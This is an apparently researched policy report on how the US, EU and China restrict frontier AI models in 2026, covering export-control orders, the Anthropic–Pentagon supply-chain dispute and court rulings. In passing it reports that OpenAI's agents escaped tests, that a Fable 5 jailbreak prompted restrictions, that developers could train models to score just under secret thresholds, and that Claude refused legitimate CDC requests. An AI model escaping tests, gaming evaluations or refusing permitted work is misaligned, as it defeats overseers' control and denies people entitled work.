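While Fable 5 was still offline, the administration also asked OpenAI to slow the release of GPT-5.6. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported on June 26 that officials wanted OpenAI to stagger the release and to approve access one customer at a time. The restricted phase lasted two weeks, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026).

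OpenAI could have refused, since the request had no known legal force. But the government had just taken a rival's best models off the market, and a two-week delay was less damaging than an open-ended one. De Mooy likewise thinks the developers probably complied because resisting would have hurt them more.

By mid-July, according to CNBC's sources, officials were also choosing the early customers for future models. De Mooy wrote on August 5 that about 100 organizations had access and that nobody had published the criteria for joining them. There is a good reason to favour some companies: the maker of a widely used operating system can protect many people by repairing its software early. The White House had just launched a clearinghouse, required by the June executive order, to coordinate such repairs. But early access is also worth money, and without published criteria, a small firm or university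 laboratory that is left out cannot show that it qualifies.

The technology industry had supported Trump partly because he promised to leave AI alone. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), by late June the administration's proposed vetting system had some people in the industry wishing for a return to Biden-style regulation.

### The unpublished framework

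The agencies finished the voluntary framework in early August. An official confirmed this to CBS News on August 3 but would not describe the contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Constantin (2026) reports that the tests and thresholds are classified, while the framework itself is unclassified but unpublished (*The White House says its AI framework is done*). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, so they knew more about the rules than their smaller competitors or the public.

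Some details leaked to Axios, and The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) repeats them. The framework reportedly covers closed models with capabilities that could threaten national security, and exempts open-source ones. During the 30-day review the model sits in a secure environment, and the company's own employees can make only limited use of it. (The Blaze also calls the framework itself classified, which conflicts with Constantin's account.)

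If the leaks are right, the restriction on employees is significant because it would limit internal use as well as release for a month. The exemption for open models is harder to defend on safety grounds, because nobody can recall them once they are released.

The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner asked who had access to it and whether it prevented developers from sharing their models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would matter for safety as well as diplomacy, since Britain's institute had helped test Fable 5 before its launch. The administration also reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models, to stop publishing its assessments.

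### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group was to reach out to AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations. That describes consultation rather than a power to block models. But according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, the Force's vice chair, Emil Michael, has said that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate", and that the executive branch has many other tools.

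The Justice Department created a Super Intelligence Task Force on November 5. It targets foreign states, criminal organizations and fraudsters who might compromise American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Its work is therefore closer to law enforcement than to approving model releases.

The latest known step is the December 3 meeting on the White House Accord, where officials and the companies also discussed AI companies' recent discoveries related to cryptography. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they repeated the government's view that these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". As of that meeting, the June letter appears to have been the only export-control order against a particular model.

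### What export-control law allows

The June letter almost certainly rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. This law lets the president control exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses, and the Commerce Department runs the licensing. The department can impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, without publishing a rule first. It did so in 2022, when it told the chipmaker Nvidia to stop selling its best AI chips to China without a licence. An export-control letter therefore lets the government act against a model quickly and without a new law.

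However, the Act covers only exports, including deemed exports, and not an American company's sales to American citizens. The June order had the effect of a complete ban only because Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality. If developers build systems that can, the same order would leave the model available to Americans and anyone who could pass as American. Greenberg Traurig was already advising companies to consider such checks. Export controls are therefore an unreliable safety veto, because an order gives less protection against a dangerous model as companies get better at complying.

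Using a model over the internet also may not count as an export, since the weights never leave the developer's machines. In older guidance on cloud computing, the Commerce Department generally treated such remote use as a service, not as an export of the software. The government could argue that a model's answers may contain controlled technology, such as instructions for attacking a computer system. But most answers contain no controlled technology, and the June order covered all of them.

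The export rules generally exclude technology and software that anyone can get freely. Once a developer has published an open model's weights, Commerce may have little left to control, so it would have to act before publication.

A company has few ways to challenge an export-control order. Federal courts can normally strike down an agency's decision if it is arbitrary or unsupported by evidence, but Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from that review. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or goes beyond what the Act permits, though judges tend to defer to the government on national security.

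If Anthropic had sued, a court would have been least free to consider its strongest argument, the factual one that the jailbreak was trivial and other models could do the same. Its better legal arguments were that remote use is not an export and that the order restricted speech, and neither depended on whether Fable 5 was dangerous. The Cato Institute writes that a company in this situation "has no way to turn to the courts". That overstates the law, but it is nearly right about whether a court would consider the model's safety. Even a company with a good case would have struggled to win it in 18 days.

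### Prior restraint and the encryption case

The First Amendment limits the government's power to stop speech before it happens, which lawyers call prior restraint. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. When a law requires permission before speech, the courts have demanded safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly, and to go to court and bear the burden of proof if they wanted to forbid a film.

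*Bernstein v. Department of Justice* applied these ideas to export controls on software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption program and wanted to publish its source code, the text that programmers write and read. The government told him he needed an export licence, and he sued. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for him, two to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to exchange ideas, so requiring a licence to publish it meant requiring government permission to speak. The rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision, and did not provide adequate court review.

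The June order had the same weaknesses. It was not based on a published standard, it had no end date, and a court could have reviewed it only narrowly. But *Bernstein* would be of limited help to a developer because it does not bind any court. The appeals court withdrew the decision later in 1999 so a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government then relaxed its encryption rules, and the rehearing never took place.

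The reasoning doesn't fully apply to AI models either. People read source code to learn how a program works, but nobody learns an idea by reading billions of weights. A developer that offers a model over the internet doesn't even publish the weights. The First Amendment therefore probably protects a written description of an algorithm better than it protects weights. It probably also protects an essay that someone writes with a model's help. A judge could accept both points and still see the June order as product regulation.

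The outcome of a constitutional challenge is uncertain and would depend heavily on how officials had used their power. An approval system limited to specific dangers, with short deadlines and a quick hearing before a judge, would have a fair chance of surviving. An unwritten system is in principle easier to challenge, but it often produces no formal decision for a court to strike down. OpenAI, for example, accepted the government's request, so it could hardly have challenged it in court.

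### Is this a licensing system?

Conner calls the American arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. In an ordinary licensing system, a company needs permission, faces a penalty if it goes ahead without it, and can read the rules in advance. The interventions of spring and summer 2026 look like this beside one another:

| Model | What officials did | Legal power they cited publicly | Reasons on the public record |
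|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, April | Opposed access for about 70 more companies | None known | Security and computing power, from unnamed sources |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals | Export controls | Fear of a jailbreak, without published evidence |
| GPT-5.6, June | Asked OpenAI to stagger the release, customer by customer | None known | Security concerns |

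The case against the label is that officials intervened only a few times and left other models alone, including Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The White House maintains that it does not approve releases, and no company has to join the framework. Even if all of this is true, a developer with a very capable new model still had to consider whether the government would object, and it knew from Anthropic's experience how damaging an objection could be.

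The arrangement gave developers less protection than licensing would. A licence protects its holder until the authority revokes it under known rules. Anthropic had worked with the US government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but the government still ordered restrictions afterwards. A developer has less reason to show officials its problems early if cooperating doesn't protect it.

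The administration has a serious case for speed and secrecy. If the NSA learned that a foreign intelligence service could use a public model to break into hospitals, an attack could come within days, while normal rule-making takes months. Publishing the evidence might teach the method to other attackers or expose a spy. Publishing the NSA's exact tests could also let a developer train a model to score just below the threshold without making it safer. De Mooy, a critic of the framework, accepts that it is reasonable for the government to review models with advanced cyber capabilities before release.

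These arguments justify much less secrecy than the administration has practised. De Mooy points out that the government published the thresholds in its older export rules, such as those for encryption key length and computer hardware performance, but kept its assessment methods classified. So a developer could work out in advance whether it needed a licence. Officials could do the same for AI by naming the kinds of hacking ability that trigger a review and keeping the test questions secret.

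The need for speed justifies acting before explaining, but it doesn't justify withholding the explanation for good. Courts can also move quickly when they have to. In 1979, a federal judge in Wisconsin considered secret evidence and blocked a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb within weeks of the government's request. (The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information, which is also a warning about how long such orders stay useful.)

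Keeping the details of a jailbreak from the public does not justify keeping them from the developer. Anthropic already held Fable's weights and was the only organization that could repair the model's safeguards. If officials had a demonstration of a dangerous jailbreak, giving Anthropic the full details on June 12 would have made the public safer sooner, and officials could have required the company to keep them confidential.

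The Cato Institute worries that a president could use the same unwritten power to punish a company for a model he considers "too woke" and call it a safety measure. The events of 2026 don't prove that this has happened. The administration restricted OpenAI as well as Anthropic, though it had no comparable quarrel with OpenAI, which suggests that officials were at least partly worried about what the models could do. But Anthropic had been fighting the Pentagon for months when the June letter arrived, and it received a binding order while OpenAI received a request. Because the administration hasn't published its reasons, outsiders can't tell how much of that difference came from the jailbreak and how much from the feud.

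## Can an AI company refuse the government's terms of use?

An American company can normally refuse to sell to the government or set conditions on a sale. The law is much less clear about what the government may do to a company whose conditions it dislikes. Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, have been fighting over this since February 2026. By late November, two courts had ruled in opposite ways on the same events.

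### Two uses that Anthropic ruled out

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Military users got a version called Claude Gov, which had looser rules than the commercial one, and could use it for foreign intelligence and offensive hacking. But the rules always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human making the decision.

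These were contract terms, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. It couldn't see the military's prompts, and it couldn't alter or shut off a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put a similar clause in every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law was not written for the kind of surveillance AI makes possible. More reliable models could eventually resolve the first objection, but the second would remain until the law changed.

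### The ultimatum

On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If he refused, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or it might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile because they treat the company as both too dangerous to buy from and too important to do without.

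Amodei refused on February 26. The next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on March 3.

On the morning of March 4, Emil Michael, who was negotiating the contract for the Pentagon, emailed Anthropic that "we are very close here". Two days earlier he had written the memo calling the company an unacceptable threat to national security.

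More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm. The company estimated that it would lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone if the measures stood.

### What the Defense Production Act can compel

Hegseth went ahead with the designation instead of using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law whose main powers expire unless Congress renews them. Congress wrote the law mainly to get defence goods delivered sooner, and it is poorly suited to making a company sell a different product.

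Its best-known tool is the priority order. The government places an order with a special rating, and a company that can fill it must accept it and serve the government ahead of other customers. The company can charge its normal price, and the Act protects it from lawsuits by customers who had to wait. Wilfully disobeying an order is a crime.

The Act also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, for example by reserving part of a data center for defence work. To control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must first find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption.

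A priority order would have been a suitable response to officials' worry in April that Anthropic was short of computing power for Mythos. The government would have paid to be served first, and Anthropic would have had a written order to challenge.

It is less clear whether the Act could have removed the two prohibitions. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may reject a rated order if the buyer won't meet its regularly established terms of sale or payment. Anthropic could argue that the prohibitions were such terms because they had applied to the Pentagon from the start. The government could answer that this exception is about matters like price and credit, and that the power to make a company accept a contract must include power over the contract's terms. It could add that Anthropic would be delivering the same software. No court appears to have settled the question.

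The government would have a weaker case for making Anthropic change the model itself. Developers can't edit an installed Claude model like ordinary software, so Anthropic would have to train a new one. The rules also let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, and Anthropic doesn't supply a Claude without safety training. Trump did use the Act in 2020 to order General Motors to make ventilators, which it had never sold, but the company was already preparing to make them. Anthropic could also argue that the First Amendment bars the government from forcing it to build a model that generates text the company has decided it shouldn't generate.

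### What a supply-chain risk designation requires

Congress created these designations because it feared that spies or saboteurs might hide flaws in the equipment the government buys. Hegseth used two statutes against Anthropic. One is Section 3252 of Title 10, which Congress first passed in the 2011 defence authorization act. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems, such as computers used for intelligence work or for commanding troops. Before doing so, he must:

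1. consult procurement officials, who under the Pentagon's rules need a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary;
2. determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available;
3. notify Congress, and explain which milder measures he considered and why they wouldn't work.

The other statute is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Except in urgent cases, it requires the government to notify the supplier and hear its response before excluding it. The supplier can then petition the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of being notified (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*), which is why Anthropic had to sue in two places.

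| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, malicious additions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious additions, taking data, or to "otherwise manipulate" the product |
| What the Pentagon can restrict | Purchases for national security systems, including from subcontractors | A supplier's products in Pentagon contracts and subcontracts |
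| Result for Anthropic | A California judge struck the designation down on August 27, 2026 | The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation on September 25, 2026 |

Neither statute lets the secretary stop contractors from doing unrelated private business with the supplier. The government conceded in court that Hegseth had no statutory basis for the wider boycott he announced.

Contractors don't have to remove Anthropic's products under FASCSA until a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. An aircraft maker could then have to stop using Claude to write software for a fighter jet, but could probably keep using it to draft advertisements for passenger planes. It is less clear whether an order would cover a contractor's general administrative work, which will depend on the facts, according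 to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

### Two courts, two results

Rita Lin, the federal judge in California, suspended the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims in August. She read Section 3252 as a law about covert sabotage, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Hegseth had also skipped required steps: the record contained no discussion of milder measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael, the negotiator, instead of the intelligence under secretary.

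During the case, the government changed its account of the danger Anthropic posed. Michael first claimed that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it couldn't reach an installed model, and the government offered no evidence that it could. The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. But the Pentagon tests each new version and decides whether to install it, and any AI supplier could try the same. The only reason specific to Anthropic was that officials no longer trusted it, partly because it had criticized them in the press. Lin concluded that the measures were unlawful retaliation for protected speech, and that the government should have given Anthropic a chance to respond before imposing them.

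The D.C. Circuit gave the government much more latitude. In April it refused to suspend the FASCSA designation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the judges as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in wartime procurement. A war with Iran had begun within days of the dispute. In September the court upheld the designation two to one.

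The majority's main argument depended on the meaning of "manipulate". According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model to refuse a task, even if it does so "with noble intentions". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought FASCSA also requires malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

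Katsas's concern about consequences is reasonable, because a refusal in the middle of an operation could lead to deaths whatever the developer's motives were. But the evidence that this might happen was weak. Claude had refused some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control, but they were using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The majority also relied on the claim that Anthropic had objected to a military operation. In the California case, neither side disputed that one executive had asked a question about the operation and that Amodei had then told the Pentagon the company had no objection.

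The majority's reading also covers nearly every AI developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics firm would become a supply-chain risk by refusing to send employees into a war zone without enough protection. If almost any supplier qualifies, the statute does little to limit whom a secretary may exclude.

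The two courts also disagreed about why Hegseth acted. The D.C. Circuit found that he was responding to the failed contract talks, not to Anthropic's public criticism. But the government had told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. She took this as a concession that accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have spared the company. If she was right, Anthropic's refusal to sign can't fully explain Hegseth's decision.

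On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argued in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

Full-court rehearings are rare, but in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks one is likely here because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. When he wrote on November 20, the court had not announced a decision. The FASCSA designation was still in force, while Lin's permanent injunction blocked the other designation.

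### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes but said it had kept similar limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

Anthropic's prohibitions applied even where the law would allow the use, whereas the contract extracts that OpenAI published show that its original limits mostly pointed to existing law and Pentagon policy. For example, they bar its models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the rules as they stood at signing, so a later secretary could not loosen the limits by rewriting a policy.

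Within days, after public criticism, the two sides added a clause that forbids deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. This brought OpenAI much closer to what Anthropic had asked for on surveillance.

OpenAI also relies on technical controls. Its models run in the cloud, behind filters that the company maintains, and some of its security-cleared engineers stay involved. Amodei, whose company had just lost the business to OpenAI, dismissed these controls as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. His criticism has some basis, because a filter can often recognize a request for malware but can't easily tell whether a list of names belongs to a lawful investigation or to mass surveillance.

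In practice, the arrangement lets OpenAI interfere with the military's work more than Anthropic could with Claude Gov. If training a model to refuse is manipulation, running filters on it surely is too. The Pentagon accepted OpenAI's filters, so technical risk was probably not its main objection to Anthropic.

In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for much of the federal government, proposed similar terms for AI bought through its main contract schedule. Its draft clause would give the government a licence to use an AI system for any lawful government purpose and forbid the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's own policies. The ban on refusals goes further than Hegseth's clause because it covers how the model behaves as well as what the contract says. Removing a refusal is harder than deleting a contract term, because developers teach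 refusals during training and can't easily remove one without weakening others. A company might have to build a separate model for the government or stop selling to it.

### Who should decide what the military may do?

The Pentagon's democratic argument is that voters choose a president and Congress writes laws and controls the budget, while nobody elected Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. Michael later said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either prohibition. If that is what they meant, it was a bad idea, because an officer under attack shouldn't have to wait for a company's executives to answer the phone. If several suppliers each had their own list of forbidden uses, commanders would also struggle to know what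 they could do with each system.

Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. The Pentagon said it had no interest in the uses Anthropic prohibited. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes a spokesman who said that mass surveillance of Americans "is illegal" and that the department didn't want weapons that operate without human involvement. Taken at face value, these statements mean that the prohibitions would have barely restricted the Pentagon and that Anthropic hardly needed them.

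They mattered because the word "lawful" rules out little where no statute governs a use. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a long record of someone's movements from their phone company. American agencies have still bought phone location data from commercial brokers without a warrant. An AI model could combine such data with purchases and social media posts to build a profile of every resident of a city. Each step might be legal, even though Congress never voted to allow this kind of profiling.

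The law restricts autonomous weapons even less, since no federal statute bans them in general. A Pentagon directive calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but a defense secretary can change it. A contract for "all lawful uses" therefore leaves much of the decision about what is allowed to the department that wants to use the model. If the use is secret, a court may never review it.

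Still, relying on companies to fill the gaps in the law would be unwise. Many people sympathize with Anthropic's two prohibitions, but another developer could use the same freedom to bar antitrust officials from using its model to investigate it. If the government can buy a similar model elsewhere, a refusal causes some expense and inconvenience but doesn't decide policy. If only one company had a suitable model, or if every developer refused the same use, the refusal would amount to a veto. Congress could keep both vendors and cabinet secretaries from having the final say by deciding for itself which uses to allow.

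### Would ending the contract have been enough?

Ending the contract would probably have met most of the Pentagon's stated needs. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors to choose from, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the military switch to another supplier if it wanted to. Lin never required the Pentagon to keep using Claude, and she wrote that it was free to choose its AI vendor.

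The government's best reply is that ending Anthropic's own contract would not remove Claude everywhere, because other companies build it into products they sell to the Pentagon. Lin answered that ordinary procurement rules can also deal with risky subcontractors, and that Michael's memo hadn't raised the problem. The rule she cited as an example mainly covers companies that the government has already suspended or debarred, which requires a separate process. But the Pentagon could also have used its new contracts to bar suppliers from using Claude on its systems. That would have taken longer than a designation, but the Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude, so it was in no great hurry.

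If the Pentagon's problem was that no other model was good enough, the designation made that problem worse by taking Claude away. A priority order under the Defense Production Act would have kept Claude available, even if the two prohibitions had stayed.

The designation mainly added a penalty. It put far more of Anthropic's revenue at risk than the Pentagon contract was worth, and it showed other suppliers what could happen if they refused. Trade associations for government contractors told the California court that their members feared similar treatment.

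## What vetoes do the European Union and China hold?

The European Union and China both have rules made for AI, whereas American officials have restrained AI developers with laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, such as controlling exports and preventing sabotage of military equipment. The EU can press a developer to withdraw a model from the European market after release. China tests public AI services before they launch, and in October 2026 it proposed licences for exporting its most capable models.

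### How the AI Act works

The AI Act, an EU law of 2024, requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to document how they built each model and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must also test it for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission, the EU's executive, says in its guidance that the rules also apply to companies based outside the EU, so OpenAI and Anthropic have to follow them.

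A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass the threshold, but these rules don't require a license, so the developer can release the model without waiting for an answer.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties, mainly through its AI Office. It has three powers:

1. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and other information from the developer.
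2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself, either because the documents don't settle whether the developer has complied or because it wants to investigate a systemic risk. An alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation.
3. Under Article 93, it can ask the developer to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

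Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats the power to demand information as the basis for the other two powers, since the office can't judge a model it knows nothing about.

Under *Article 93*, the European Commission "may request" a withdrawal, but a developer that refuses risks a fine under Article 101 of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the limit would be €1.5 billion. The Commission can also settle a case without a withdrawal by holding talks with the developer and, if the developer offers to reduce the risk, making that promise legally binding.

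### Evaluation, appeal and emergencies

The European Commission's *Article 92* mentions access to a model through an API or its source code. The European Commission's more detailed *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which followed in July, also lets evaluators request the weights and access to the machines that run the model. Evaluators can have at least as much access as the developer's own employees, and they can make the developer turn off logs that would reveal what they are testing. By comparison, the METR staff whom Anthropic admitted voluntarily cannot see the architecture of its models. If the Commission hires outside experts, it must check their ties to developers over at least the previous 12 months.

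Developers get more protection in the EU than they had in the United States in June. Before the Commission fines a company, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The company's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the Commission's evidence without redactions, though not its internal papers. The company can then challenge the fine in the EU's courts. For other measures, the Act borrows the safeguards of EU product law, as a recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* explains. Those safeguards require the authority to state its exact grounds and, unless the matter is urgent, to give the company at least ten working days to respond. The US government did not give Anthropic its exact grounds or that much time to respond.

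These protections take time. In the hypothetical example above, a tester could jailbreak the model, and the repair would take three months. If the developer released the model in Europe anyway, the AI Office would have to request the test results, reproduce the jailbreak and hear the company's side. The company might well finish the repair before the Commission decided the case.

In an emergency, the July rules let the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission needs both an urgent risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act. A seriously dangerous model would often involve a breach, because developers have a broad duty to reduce systemic risks. This power is the closest the EU comes to a veto before release, because the wording seems to cover models not yet available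 in Europe.

The emergency power may be vulnerable in court. The Commission adopted the July rules under two articles of the Act that let it settle the details of evaluations and of proceedings that can lead to fines. A developer could argue that the power to ban a model, even temporarily, goes well beyond such details, and that only the EU's legislators could create it.

### What a European ban would miss

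Withdrawing a model from the European market protects Europeans from the model's own faults, such as bad medical advice. It protects them much less from attackers, because a criminal in another country could still use the model to hack a hospital in Lyon. The developer might withdraw the model everywhere, as Anthropic did in June, but the Act wouldn't require it to.

The Act is also weak on internal deployment. Its duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market, so they don't cover a new model that an American developer uses only for its own research in California. They also don't cover tests like those from which OpenAI's agents escaped in 2026.

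The Commission does not appear to have restricted, withdrawn or recalled any model by early December 2026, four months after its powers began. It may have sent information requests, which need not become public. Models on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the Commission cannot yet bring some potential cases.

### China's test before launch

In China, the main check comes before the public can use a model. Since August 2023, national rules on generative AI have required a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, for any public service that could influence opinion or mobilize people. In practice, this covers most chatbots. A company applies through the regulator's provincial office, and officials in Beijing make the final decision. The company can't lawfully launch the service without the filing,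 so it works much like a licence.

Under a technical standard from 2024, the company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from inciting people to overthrow the state to discrimination and theft of trade secrets. Testers put at least 1,000 of these to the model, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a separate set of forbidden questions. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of a harmless set, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything. Staff must also check at least 4,000 samples of the training data by hand and find at least 96 percent acceptable.

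These tests mostly cover political and social content. The standard lists malware and biological weapons as risks developers should pay attention to but sets no pass mark for either, so a Chinese model as good at hacking as Mythos could in principle pass. The rules also exempt companies that don't offer their models to the public in mainland China. They therefore don't restrict internal deployment or, apparently, publishing weights for foreigners to download.

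Officials use this system routinely. By the end of 2024, the regulator had listed 302 services that had completed the filing. The published list doesn't show how many applications failed or how often companies changed their models to pass, so it is hard to say how often the system works as a veto.

### Steering without seizure

Chinese officials have other ways to influence developers. State-owned companies are building large computing centers, and access to them matters because American export controls have left Chinese developers short of advanced chips. Officials can also reward cooperative firms with government purchases, work through Communist Party channels, or give informal "guidance" that is risky to ignore.

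China's power to approve or block investments is more visible. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents and had moved to Singapore. Chinese authorities reviewed the deal on security grounds and had it reversed despite the company's move, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

Beijing has so many ways to control its AI companies that it has little need to take them over. The Cairo Review calls this approach "state steering" and argues that seizing a leading developer would damage what makes it valuable. Chinese AI depends on competition among private firms and on young engineers who could leave. A seized company might lose its best researchers and start working to please officials instead of customers. As signs that Beijing understands this, the article cites policy documents that promise better pay for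 scientists, easier movement between companies and institutes, and support for private firms.

The argument is persuasive about ownership but less so about restraint. In 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group's share sale two days before trading was due to begin. The next year, the government banned most for-profit tutoring in school subjects, which wiped out much of the industry. Beijing didn't nationalize these businesses, but it accepted huge commercial losses to impose its policies. It might do the same to an AI company that resisted guidance.

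According to the Cairo Review, harder measures would become likely if an indispensable developer defied the state, a model caused a serious security or political incident, or a crisis broke out over Taiwan. Even then, in its forecast, officials would begin with tighter licensing, mandatory access for the government and limits on foreign users. State shareholding is also possible. *China, US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different* (Zhang, 2026) discusses reports that both Beijing and Washington were considering stakes in leading AI companies.

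### The plan to license AI exports

In June 2026, Chinese officials led by the Ministry of Commerce began closed-door talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to the country's best models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026). The options ranged from simple registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the ministry was also consulting chip companies.

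On October 16, the Chinese government published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports. It would forbid exports of six and require a licence for the other 17, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). The forbidden group includes models trained on "core data" (the state's most sensitive category of data) and some AI systems that write malicious code, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

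A company would need a licence to export the weights or other core technology of a large model that meets any one of these tests:

- Its training used at least 10²⁶ operations. ChinaTalk found no released Chinese model at this level as of October 20; the largest had used about a fifth as much.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Four Chinese models had reached this size, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.
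- It ranks among the world's top ten.

The last test gives officials the most discretion. A model can qualify through performance, safety, training efficiency or how often people use it, and the draft doesn't name the rankings that count. *From "Apprentice" to Practitioner* (2026), published by the Singapore research institute RSIS, describes "calibrated discretion and opacity" as a strength of China's export controls in general. Developers could avoid the parameter test more easily than this one, by building a model just under the limit.

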